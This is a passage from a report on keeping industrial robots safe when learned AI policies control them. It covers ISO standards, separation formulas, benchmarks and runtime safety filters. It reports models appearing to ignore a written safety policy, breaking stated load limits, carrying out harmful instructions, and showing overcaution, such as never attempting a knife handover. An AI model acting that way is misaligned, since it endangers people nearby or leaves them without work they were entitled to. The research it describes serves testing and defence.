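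The limits apply to what the hardware can do with no safety function restricting it. A large arm is therefore still Class II even if software keeps it below 250 millimetres per second. This is sensible because a wrong setting or a failed monitor could remove the software's speed limit, but not the physical limits of a weak motor.

The 50-newton limit comes from research at the University of Mainz on when pressure starts to hurt, and it is below the pain threshold for every part of the body that the researchers tested. Part 1 assumes that the force acts on at least half a square centimetre, which makes 100 newtons per square centimetre at most, also below the threshold. (Ferraro and colleagues point out that a table in the draft uses a full square centimetre instead, and ask for clarification.)

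An integrator who buys a Class I robot can't rely on its class alone. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a protective stop that has to halt both the arm, at performance level (PL) b, and the gripper, at PL c. If the integrator doesn't know the exact failure rates, the whole function counts as PL b at best. For a dangerous process that needs PL d, the integrator would have to add an external safety function or find an arm with better electronics.

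### How far away a person has to be

Part 2 recognises three ways for people and robots to share a space while the robot works. In hand-guided control, a person moves the arm by pulling on it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it from causing injury. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure where people are, and the robot slows or stops before anybody can reach it.

For separation monitoring, the designer has to calculate how close a person may come before the stop begins. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 document whose requirements ISO has mostly moved into Part 2, gave a formula for this, which simplifies to:

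$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + A$$

*S* is the smallest permitted distance, *v_h* is the person's speed, and *v_r* is the robot's speed towards her. *T_r* is the reaction time, from the moment she comes too close until braking begins, and *T_s* is the braking time. *B* is the distance the robot travels while braking. *A* stands for allowances, such as errors in the measured positions and how far a hand can reach past the sensor before it is detected. Part 2 now covers the separation distance in a binding annex, from which a designer has to take the exact terms.

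The person goes on walking until the arm is standing still, so her speed counts for both times. The robot moves at full speed only during the reaction time, and *B* covers the rest. Suppose she walks at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption when nobody measures her speed, and the robot moves at 1.0 metre per second. It reacts in 0.1 seconds and then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. With allowances of 0.2 metres:

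$$S = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 1.0 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 \text{ m}$$

The worker in the warehouse labels boxes 1.5 metres beyond the arm's reach, so she can stay at her bench while the arm runs at this speed. But suppose the warehouse replaces the scanner with a camera system that takes 0.2 seconds longer to detect her:

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.6 + 1.0 \times 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.61 \text{ m}$$

Now she is 11 centimetres too close whenever the arm is at full stretch on her side. Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to the required distance, because she and the robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second. The warehouse could move her bench, or it could slow the arm to a little under 0.9 metres per second. The slower speed would bring the required distance back to 1.5 metres if the arm brakes just as hard.

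Response time matters as much as accuracy in a system that detects people. A camera that recognises every person correctly but half a second late requires much more clear space around the robot than a faster, simpler scanner that only detects that something is there.

### A gentle arm with a knife

Power and force limiting doesn't keep people and the robot apart, so the arm has to be harmless when it touches someone. Designers use light arms, rounded covers and padding. The robot also measures the load on its joints and stops when that load is higher than its own motion would produce. In a sudden collision, the force may peak before the arm can react, so the arm also has to move slowly.

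IBF Solutions explains that Part 2 gives limits for two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps part of the body, such as a hand against a table, and the person can't pull away. In transient contact, the robot pushes the person, who can move with the push. Both kinds have limits on force, which matter for broad surfaces such as the side of the robot's arm, and on pressure, which matter for sharp edges on tools and workpieces. Part 2 also has an annex on validating such installations.

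Consider a Class I arm that pushes with its full 50 newtons. On half a square centimetre of smooth plastic that makes 100 newtons per square centimetre, which doesn't hurt. If the same arm holds a blunt knife whose edge touches the skin along 2 centimetres and is a tenth of a millimetre wide, the force acts on only 0.02 square centimetres:

$$\frac{50 \text{ N}}{0.02 \text{ cm}^2} = 2{,}500 \text{ N/cm}^2$$

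That is 25 times the pressure, and a sharp knife would make it far higher. The robot is still Class I because the class describes only the arm, whose weight, speed and force haven't changed.

The 2025 standard uses "collaborative" to describe applications, never robots. ISO defines a collaborative task as a part of the robot's sequence in which the person and the robot application are inside the same safeguarded space. An application that includes one such task is collaborative, even if nobody may approach the robot during the rest of its cycle. A manufacturer can sell an arm with built-in force limiting, but cannot know whether the customer will fit a suction cup or a blade. Similarly, ISO's introduction to Part 2 contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. A light arm carrying the bolt may need a fence more than a bigger arm carrying the tissues.

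### The same limits around a learned policy

These functions work regardless of how the robot chose its motion, so they also limit a learned policy, provided that the policy can't change their settings. This is the best argument for using conventional robot safety with learned software. If the policy in the warehouse misidentifies a shadow as a box and swings the arm towards the bench at 2 metres per second, the speed monitor stops the arm, just as it would if a technician had typed a wrong number into the old program.

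A learned policy may need the safety functions more often, though, just as a learned controller might on the pressure vessel. If the speed monitor has a hidden fault, a fixed program that never comes near the limit could run safely for years, but a policy that exceeds the limit once an hour will move the arm too fast within the hour.

The settings can also stop matching what the robot is doing. The integrator sets the weight of the load and the position of the tool's tip in the controller. A fixed program picks up only the boxes those values were chosen for, but a learned policy may pick up two boxes that are stuck together. If the extra weight increases the moving mass by half and the braking force stays the same, the arm in the first separation example needs 0.45 seconds and about 0.22 metres to stop. The required separation distance then grows from 1.09 to about 1.4 metres, but the safety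 controller still uses 1.09.

Long objects cause a similar problem. Suppose the controller limits the tool tip to 250 millimetres per second, and the tip is 20 centimetres from the joint that is turning. If the gripper picks up a pole whose far end is a metre from that joint, the far end can move at 1,250 millimetres per second, five times the limit, without triggering the speed monitor.

Even with correct settings, the safety functions can't check whether the task makes sense. An arm could lower the hot bolt from ISO's example into the box of tissues without exceeding any speed, force or position limit, so they wouldn't stop it. With a conventional robot, the integrator can rule this out beforehand by reading the program to see what the arm will carry and where it will put it, but a learned policy has no such list of steps to check.

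## What changes when a learned model chooses the motions?

A learned policy is a set of numbers, often billions, that training adjusts until the outputs match recorded examples or earn a high score. An engineer can run the policy and watch what the arm does, but there are no steps to read, and no single line of code sets how close the arm may swing to the bench.

### Choosing motions, making plans, keeping balance

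A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. VLAs mostly learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, often by remote control, and training adjusts the model until it produces similar motions from similar images. The output is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of motions that the robot carries out before it calls the model again. In the warehouse, the VLA might receive a picture of the conveyor and the instruction "put the next box on the pallet" and return the next half second of movement.

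A language model can also work one level higher, as a planner that calls named skills. Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the University of Michigan, asked their planner to put everything on a table into a bowl except a red block and a tuna can. The planner split this into four subgoals, one per item, and called a VLA for the first. When a monitoring program reported a collision with the bowl, the planner switched to a different skill for placing objects. When the VLA reached for the wrong object instead of an orange, the planner tried a separate grasping skill and then returned to the VLA. Across 126 tasks, the system succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 12% for the best rival system.

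Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 works similarly. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers register VLAs or navigation functions as tools for the model to call, so the list of tools also limits what the model can make the robot do. The model must judge from video when to move from one step to the next, and it often misjudges. When Google's engineers divided tasks into five stages of completion, it assigned 57.4% of video frames to the right stage.

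Some engineers now leave out the skills and let a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra move the arm directly. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the harm such robots can do, cites an NVIDIA test that compared Astra with π0.5, a widely used VLA. Astra succeeded far more often but took about 285 times as long per call.

Walking robots usually learn by trial and error, because balance is hard to demonstrate by remote control. Engineers let a simulated robot try to walk millions of times. The training program awards points for moving forward, subtracts them for falling or wasting energy, and adjusts the policy towards whatever scored well. It also varies the friction of the floor and shoves the simulated robot from the side. The finished policy reads the joint angles and the tilt of the body many times a second and outputs a target for each joint. Training only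 shapes behaviour that affects the score, so it won't discourage the robot from treading on someone's foot unless doing so loses points.

These uses are starting to merge. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google's newest VLA controls an entire humanoid, including its legs, so one learned model now determines where both the hand and the feet go.

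### A person steps in during a chunk

A VLA's response time to a person depends on how long each call takes and how long each chunk lasts. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) measured both for π0.5 on a laptop processor. The model first encodes the camera images and the instruction, then refines random numbers in ten passes into ten small movements of the gripper. The robot carries out one movement every 50 milliseconds, so a chunk lasts half a second. The chunk runs open-loop, as Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) describe it in *VLPSA*, so no new camera image can affect the policy's commands until the next call.

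Each call took 343 milliseconds. Suppose the robot waits for each call to finish before moving, and the worker leaves her bench just after the camera takes a picture.

| Time since the picture | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The model starts work on a picture without her in it |
| 343 ms | The robot starts the first of ten movements |
| 843 ms | The chunk ends and the camera takes a new picture, with her in it |
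| 1,186 ms | The robot starts the first movement that could take her into account |

At 1.6 metres per second, she walks 1.9 metres in that time, and her bench is only 1.5 metres beyond the arm's reach. If the warehouse removed the scanner and relied on the policy to detect her, these 1.19 seconds would be the reaction time in the formula for separation distance, and the required distance would grow from 1.09 metres to about 3.9 metres.

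Agarwal shortened the call to 177 milliseconds, partly by removing an unused camera slot and halving the number of passes. The shorter call would reduce the distance to about 3 metres. A robot that computes the next chunk while carrying out the current one would do about as well, even with the slower calls.

All of this assumes that the policy stops the arm once she appears in a picture. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a VLA has no input marking free space. It learns to stop for people only if its training examples include stopping for them, and a demonstrator alone in a laboratory may never have had to stop for anyone. The scanner can still cut the power in the middle of a chunk.

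### Compared with a PLC program

A PLC and a learned policy both turn sensor readings into commands, but engineers can know much less about the policy in advance.

| | PLC program | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Written conditions, such as "above 3.75 bar, close the valve" | Examples to imitate or a score to maximise |
| Inputs | A limited number of signals with known ranges | Hundreds of thousands of pixel values, often with free text |
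| Repeatability | The same inputs and stored values give the same output | Many policies start from random numbers, so the same picture can lead to different motions |
| What a passed test shows | The rule works, including for values between the tested ones if the logic is simple | The policy worked in that scene and will probably, but not certainly, work in similar ones |
| How engineers find a fault | They trace the wrong output back to a line of logic | They collect failures, look for a pattern and test guesses about the cause |
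| What an update changes | The edited lines and whatever depends on them | Possibly any behaviour, because new training can adjust all the numbers |

Engineers can remove the deliberate randomness by fixing the starting numbers. That helps them replay a recorded failure, but the camera in a working warehouse never produces exactly the same picture twice.

The last row matters most for permissions. Suppose the supplier retrains the policy because it keeps misjudging boxes wrapped in reflective film. With a PLC program, a reviewer could compare the old and new versions line by line and concentrate the tests on what had changed, but comparing two versions of the policy shows only that millions of numbers differ slightly. The new version may handle reflective boxes well but swing wider with ordinary ones, so the warehouse would have to repeat its old tests as well as run new ones. Anybody with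 permission to load a new model can therefore change far more than they intend to.

### Wrong object, bad path, harmful task

A learned policy can misread the scene, for example by taking the worker's toolbox for a carton. It can also identify the right carton but move badly, so that the arm's elbow hits a post. Or it can carry out a dangerous instruction smoothly and accurately, such as one to stack a leaking drum of solvent next to a heater. A boundary or force limit may stop the bad movement, but it probably won't stop the robot from putting the drum by the heater.

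Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, tested all three in simulation. They generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, trained eight VLAs on them, and gave the VLAs 60 tasks of four types. Any breach of a safety rule, such as touching an obstacle, ended the run and counted as a failure. The hardest third of the tasks contained conditions that the demonstrations had left out, such as unfamiliar objects or hand positions. The best model overall was π0.5, with these rates of safe success:

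| Type of task | Basic version | Objects shifted or moving | Conditions absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping an object by a safe part | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Working with a simulated person | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Avoiding clutter on a table | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |

An older model, OpenVLA, never got above 22%.

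Most of the failures did no damage. In the basic clutter tasks, π0.5 hit something in only 2.7% of runs and failed without a collision in roughly 39%. Sometimes the arm stopped too cautiously, wavered until time ran out, or moved into a position from which it couldn't continue. In scenes with several similar objects, the VLAs often gripped the wrong one firmly without hitting anything. This mistake is harmless when the objects are soup bowls but could be serious if they were bottles of chemicals.

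A robot can also become more dangerous while its success rate barely changes. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects in the basic clutter tasks, safe success fell only slightly, from 58.0% to 56.3%, but collisions rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. A warehouse that tracked only how many boxes reached the pallet might not notice this.

### Harm without a collision

Cui and colleagues tested two other models on harmful instructions by showing them a picture and a request and recording whether they refused. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious requests, 40% of requests with a physical hazard that the model had to foresee, and 20% of requests with a subtler trap. RynnBrain refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively. The test measured judgement about a still picture, since neither model had to move a robot.

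*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests, which covers everyday accidents using reports from US hospital emergency departments. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely type of injury in 319 written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. Scores fell as the questions came closer to a robot's work. The top models scored 74% when asked whether a proposed action would make an injury more or less likely. When the scenarios were videos instead of text, accuracy in recognising the risk was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1.

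The models did worst when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture. One set of instructions stated that each arm could carry 10 kilograms and that the robot must not lift anything over 20. The models then had to point to objects that the robot could handle. They broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. A model can therefore describe dangers well and still choose the wrong object to lift.

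Those models are more than a year old. In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests planners working with a VLA. According to Parada, it measures whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. She also calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and detecting nearby people, but this is a developer's judgement of its own product.

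Zhu and colleagues let current models control robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. They counted a run as harmful if it caused harm or created a clear danger of it, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand. Without added safeguards, the share of harmful runs ranged from 9% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77% for Grok 4.7 on the physical arm. For GPT-6 Astra, 11% of its 276 simulated runs were harmful. Each model had only 13 physical runs, so Astra's physical rate of 15% represents two runs.

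The models carried out many of the harmful actions competently. Claude Opus 5.5 put a phone into a bowl of water, as instructed. GPT-6 Astra delivered a cup of milk to the right basket but carried it over a power strip. In another run, Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy one round earlier. Grok 4.7 and the smaller GPT-6 Luna often moved the robot badly as well. Both struck the tabletop, and Zhu and colleagues left Luna out of the physical tests to protect the operators.

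Excessive caution was also a problem, so a low harm rate may mean only that the robot does very little. On the physical robot, Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol never managed to move a cleaver safely around a person's hand or to pass somebody a small knife. Some trials ended with the knife far from the hand, and in many others the robot never began the movement. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but safely completed only 28% of them.

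Researchers had warned about harmful instructions before these models existed. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hundt, Azeem and others, *LLM-driven robots risk enacting discrimination, violence, and unlawful actions*, as evidence that robots run by such models may follow hazardous commands. Refusing hazardous commands is only part of the solution, because a harmless request can also lead to danger, as with the request to move the milk, where the danger came from the route.

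### What a fixed program can't do

The warehouse had a good reason to replace a fixed program that always closed the gripper at the same point. If a box arrives at an odd angle, such a program may crush a corner or drop the box halfway to the pallet. A learned policy starts each chunk from a new picture, so it can correct its grip or try again. Similarly, a walking policy trained on thousands of simulated shoves can step quickly to the side when somebody bumps into the robot, while a robot that repeats a fixed sequence of steps would probably fall.

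Cui and colleagues measured some of this flexibility by changing the camera angle, the lighting and background, the robot's starting position and other conditions one at a time. π0.5 succeeded in 56% to 61% of runs, compared with 58% before the changes. In another experiment, every demonstration had curved around an obstacle, but when the researchers removed the obstacles, the model moved straight to the target. This suggests it had learned more than a set of memorised paths.

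Fixed programs also contain mistakes, as the incidents analysed by Britain's safety regulator showed. With a fixed program, though, engineers are more likely to find a mistake before it causes an incident, and they can usually confirm that they have corrected it.

Cui and colleagues also compared π0.5 with CuRobo, conventional motion-planning software that uses the positions of the robot and the obstacles to calculate a collision-free path. In the unfamiliar scenes with a hand holding an object, CuRobo succeeded in 87.0% of runs and had no collisions. π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% and had collisions in 10.0%.

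This is strong evidence that conventional planning is safer when the software has the exact position of every object. But CuRobo received those positions from the simulator, whereas π0.5 worked from camera images. In a warehouse, CuRobo would need a camera system to locate the worker's hand, and that system could be wrong or late. CuRobo also computes a new path for each scene rather than running a fixed program. The result therefore doesn't show whether the warehouse's old program was safer than its new policy. Finding out would require running both on the same boxes and counting dropped loads as well as collisions.

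### Training a policy to be safer

The simplest remedy is to give the policy more examples of safe behaviour. When Cui and colleagues increased the demonstrations per task from 50 to 500, the collision rate in the unfamiliar hand-object scenes fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. Their test design implies that each rate comes from about 150 runs, so the difference is about four collisions and could be chance. Even if the improvement is real, ten times as much data reduced collisions by only about a fifth.

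*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) explains that a VLA trained by imitation may not learn to handle risky situations if the demonstrations don't include any. Cui and colleagues used only safe demonstrations, and they list the lack of unsafe examples as a limitation.

Developers can also write safety rules in words. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the first ASIMOV test, explores written "constitutions" for robots and ways to amend them automatically. Written rules suit a planner better than a VLA. Tabbara and colleagues found that an explicit safety instruction can have little effect on the motions a VLA produces. Planners don't always follow written rules either. Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini 4 Argon a written safety policy, and the model appeared to ignore the policy in some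 simulated runs.

Jindal and colleagues trained models on examples that reason through a robot's physical limits before answering. These models respected those limits in pictures better than all the leading general-purpose models did. The existing models also improved with more time to reason, but a robot can't always wait for a longer answer when a person is walking towards it.

Constrained training builds safety into the trial-and-error process itself. The training program keeps a second score, called the cost, for events such as collisions. It then looks for the policy π that earns the most reward while keeping the average cost within a limit *d*:

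$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here *r_t* is the reward at each step, *c_t* is the cost, and 𝔼 is the average over the training runs. Cui and colleagues describe SafeVLA, a 2025 method, as adding explicit safety objectives to training so that the model copes better with rare failures and changed conditions.

Such a constraint is weak because it limits only an average. Suppose the limit allows one collision per 1,000 runs, and one training run in 1,000 involves a box wrapped in reflective film. The policy could collide every time it meets such a box and still satisfy the constraint. If the warehouse then signs a customer who wraps half of all boxes in film, the same policy would collide in half of its runs. The constraint provides no guarantee for types of scene that never occurred in training. Wilkinson and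 colleagues likewise argue that learned safety in general depends on how well the model learned, so it gives no independent geometric guarantee in configurations the model has not encountered.

Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that its on-device VLA has limited ability to handle tasks unlike those it trained on. The company's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends connecting the VLA to separate safety-critical controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force. The terms of use in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) forbid safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone.

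## Can a separate safety filter keep a learned policy within limits?

The separate controllers that Google DeepMind recommends don't always have to stop the arm. A safety filter is a program between the policy and the motors that checks each command and changes or blocks any that would break a stated limit. With a filter, the warehouse's arm might slow down or steer around the worker, whereas the scanner would cut the power. But the filter has to act while the arm can still avoid her.

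### A capable controller and a simple one

Engineers were combining trusted and untrusted controllers long before VLAs existed. One such design is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to computer scientist Lui Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and safely update control software while the systems were running.

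Simplex has three parts. A high-performance controller does the work and doesn't have to be proven safe. A simple controller can take over to keep the system out of danger, but it doesn't need to be able to do the job. A monitor switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how this works in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its simple controller is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The warehouse already has a crude version of Simplex, with the policy as the high-performance controller, the brakes as the simple one, and the scanner and safety controller as the monitor.

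Engineers disagree about which parts need to be proven safe. Some verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller thoroughly in advance, so that the complex controller can stay unverified. Others have the system keep calculating a safe fallback as it runs and switch to the latest one when necessary. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checking safety during operation can replace advance proof of the backup controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally output unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

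The system also needs a way to return control to the learned policy after a simple controller takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. That may suit an experimental controller that has just failed, but a warehouse arm has to resume work after every interruption.

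### The last moment to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no limit, from recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system within the limits permanently. If the arm must stay at least 0.2 metres from the worker, a state in which it is 0.3 metres away and moving towards her at 1 metre per second is admissible but not recoverable.

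Suppose she stands still and the arm brakes at 2 metres per second squared, like the Doosan arm. From 1 metre per second it needs 0.25 metres to stop, so the last recoverable distance is 0.45 metres. If the monitor checks 20 times a second, the arm can move another 0.05 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch at:

$$d = 0.2 + \frac{1.0^2}{2 \times 2} + 1.0 \times 0.05 = 0.5 \text{ m}$$

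If she might walk towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, she could cover another 0.88 metres in the 0.05 seconds before braking starts and the half second of braking. The monitor would then have to switch at 1.38 metres.

Reachability analysis, the general form of this calculation, works out every state a system could reach from its current one, given what it and its surroundings might do. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies it to autonomous vehicles. The monitor computes a set of the vehicle's possible future positions and switches to the safety controller if that set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set.

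The calculation can also run backwards from the failure. Let *h(s)* be the safety margin in state *s*, with negative values meaning failure. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Tabbara and colleagues use in their filter, assigns each state the value:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; h(s_t)$$

For each possible way of controlling the robot, π, the formula finds the smallest margin that would ever occur, then picks the π that makes this smallest margin as large as possible. If *V* is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The last moment to switch is just before *V* reaches zero.

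Two numbers, distance and speed, are enough to describe a braking arm approaching a motionless person. An arm with seven joints requires a position and a speed for each joint, and the people and boxes around it add more variables. Classical Hamilton-Jacobi methods require a system with few variables and known dynamics, so researchers often approximate the value function *V* with a neural network, and that approximation can be wrong.

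### Slowing down before the limit

A full switch to the brakes interrupts the work. A control barrier function lets a filter correct commands gradually instead. The function *h* again measures the distance from danger and is zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here *ḣ* is how fast the margin changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all when it is zero. If the condition always holds, the margin after time *t* is at least its starting value multiplied by *e* to the power of −α*t*, which never reaches zero.

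Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter picks the one closest to the policy's command:

$$u_{safe} = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{policy} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

If the policy's command is already allowed, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

In one dimension, the optimisation reduces to a speed limit. Let *d* be the distance to the worker, who stands still, and let the arm stay at least 0.2 metres away, so that *h* = *d* − 0.2. If the arm approaches at speed *v*, the margin shrinks at that speed and *ḣ* = −*v*. With α set to 2 per second, the condition becomes:

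$$v \le 2\,(d - 0.2)$$

Suppose the policy keeps commanding 1.0 metre per second.

| Distance to the worker | Remaining margin | Highest allowed speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 0.7 m | 1.4 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arm slowly approaches the 0.2-metre line without crossing it. But if a badly calibrated camera overstates every distance by 0.1 metres, the filter enforces *v* ≤ 2(*d* + 0.1 − 0.2), or 2(*d* − 0.1), and the arm settles 0.1 metres from the worker, half the intended distance. The filter's log would show a positive margin throughout, so nobody could find the error by reading it.

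The condition is stricter when a person walks towards the arm, because her speed also reduces the margin. If she approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the arm's allowed approach speed becomes 2(*d* − 0.2) − 1.6. This is zero at a distance of 1 metre and −1.0 at 0.5 metres, where the arm has to back away at 1 metre per second. A filter that treats her as stationary would still let the arm approach at 0.6 metres per second at that distance.

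### VLPSA and an earlier filter

In a real cell, *h* has to come from camera images. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a filter that derives *h* this way for a VLA without retraining it. At the start of a task, a vision-language model is given a picture and names the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras measure its shape, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The filter then keeps the two ellipsoids apart, and its optimisation takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step.

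To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from an existing robot benchmark. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and one with it in the arm's path. Running each version 50 times gives 1,600 episodes.

VLPSA (Wilkinson and colleagues, September 2026) extended the protection to the whole arm. Its software divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation to compute a value *h* that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. The same equation describes the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls stay at zero degrees. The value rises smoothly away from the obstacles, however irregular their shapes. The filter then applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points spread over the arm and whatever the gripper is holding, and thickens the obstacles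 slightly to cover the gaps between the points.

Smaller cells represent a cluttered table more accurately but take longer to compute. With 1-centimetre cells throughout a space 2.4 metres across, each update took 262 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. Wilkinson and colleagues used 3-centimetre cells for most of the space and 1-centimetre cells around the task, which took 8.5 milliseconds per update.

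They then ran 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes with each method, using the same VLA, π0.5:

| | π0.5 alone | AEGIS | VLPSA without protection for held objects | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 91.2% |
| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 52.2% | 55.5% |
| Task completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 38.0% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had collisions in 8.8% of episodes, about a third of AEGIS's 27.0%. Their rates of completing the task without a collision, 52.1% and 54.4%, are too close to show which is better. In 39% of VLPSA's episodes the arm hit nothing but still failed at the task, compared with 19% for AEGIS and 5% for π0.5 alone (the top row minus the bottom row). The extra protection mostly turned collisions into unfinished tasks. That is worthwhile when the robot works next to a person, but the warehouse would need somebody to deal with the unfinished boxes.

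The averages also combine very different results for different types of task. Of the tasks with several steps in a row, VLPSA completed 50.2% without a collision and AEGIS completed 26.0%. On the group that varies the task's goal, AEGIS did better, with 76.8% to VLPSA's 53.2%.

Wilkinson and colleagues made this comparison easier for AEGIS by giving it the correct obstacle in each scene instead of relying on a vision-language model to identify it. They also changed the control rate and the scoring, so their results don't match those of Hu and colleagues, who found that 68.9% of episodes were collision-free with AEGIS and 17.1% with π0.5 alone.

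### The remaining collisions, and the trials on real arms

A filter that protects the whole arm and has a complete map should in principle prevent every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons why VLPSA didn't. Some obstacles were never in view of the cameras. Held objects sometimes slipped in the gripper, so the filter protected the wrong volume. The simulator also calculates contact with simplified shapes that can stick out beyond the visible objects, so the arm could bump into an invisible edge, get knocked off its commanded motion and then hit the object itself. The researchers had already excluded contacts in which the visible objects neither overlapped nor moved, so the 8.8% is not simply a count of such artefacts.

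The hardware trial used π0.5, trained on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl on an empty table, to control a Franka arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The policy produced a new action chunk 10 times a second, the software updated the map 40 times a second, and the filter ran 150 times a second, so it could correct the arm in the middle of a chunk. On a cluttered table, the unfiltered policy moved the banana but hit several objects, while the filtered policy did the same task without touching any. In a longer trial with the filter, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace, and the arm avoided them and completed the task twice.

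These demonstrations show that the system can run fast enough on a real arm, but they don't include a collision rate. Part of the evidence that the arm stayed safe is a plot of *h*, which was positive throughout. Because *h* comes from the filter's own map, the plot can't show an obstacle that the map missed, just as the log of the miscalibrated camera couldn't.

The map also has deliberate gaps. The software deletes sensor readings very close to the arm's surface, because otherwise the arm would move to avoid itself. It clears the area around the target too, because the gripper has to touch the target. A hand resting on the arm could therefore disappear from the map, and so presumably could a hand reaching for the target.

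Agarwal counted outcomes on a physical arm, but only for 16 episodes with his filter and 16 without it. The filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks one moving obstacle by camera. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 episodes with the filter and 11 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. In simulation, with 624 episodes for each of six patterns of movement, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%.

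### Deciding what to avoid

AEGIS needs the name of one obstacle, and in VLPSA's hardware trial the software took the targets from the task description. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to read the target from the VLA itself. A VLA contains many attention heads, components that give more weight to some parts of the image than to others. In π0.5, one head reliably concentrated on the object the arm was about to approach. The paper's filter, KNOWS, exempts that object and treats every other tracked object as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, KNOWS avoids them all. Reading the head takes less than a millisecond, so the filter can update the target at every step.

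Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter that received the exact obstacle position at the start and never updated it. With stationary obstacles, the two performed about equally well on many tasks, but KNOWS allowed more collisions on the longest ones (39.5% against 14.0% when the obstacle stood in the arm's path). When obstacles moved during the task, KNOWS allowed collisions in 27% of episodes on average, compared with 71% for the other filter.

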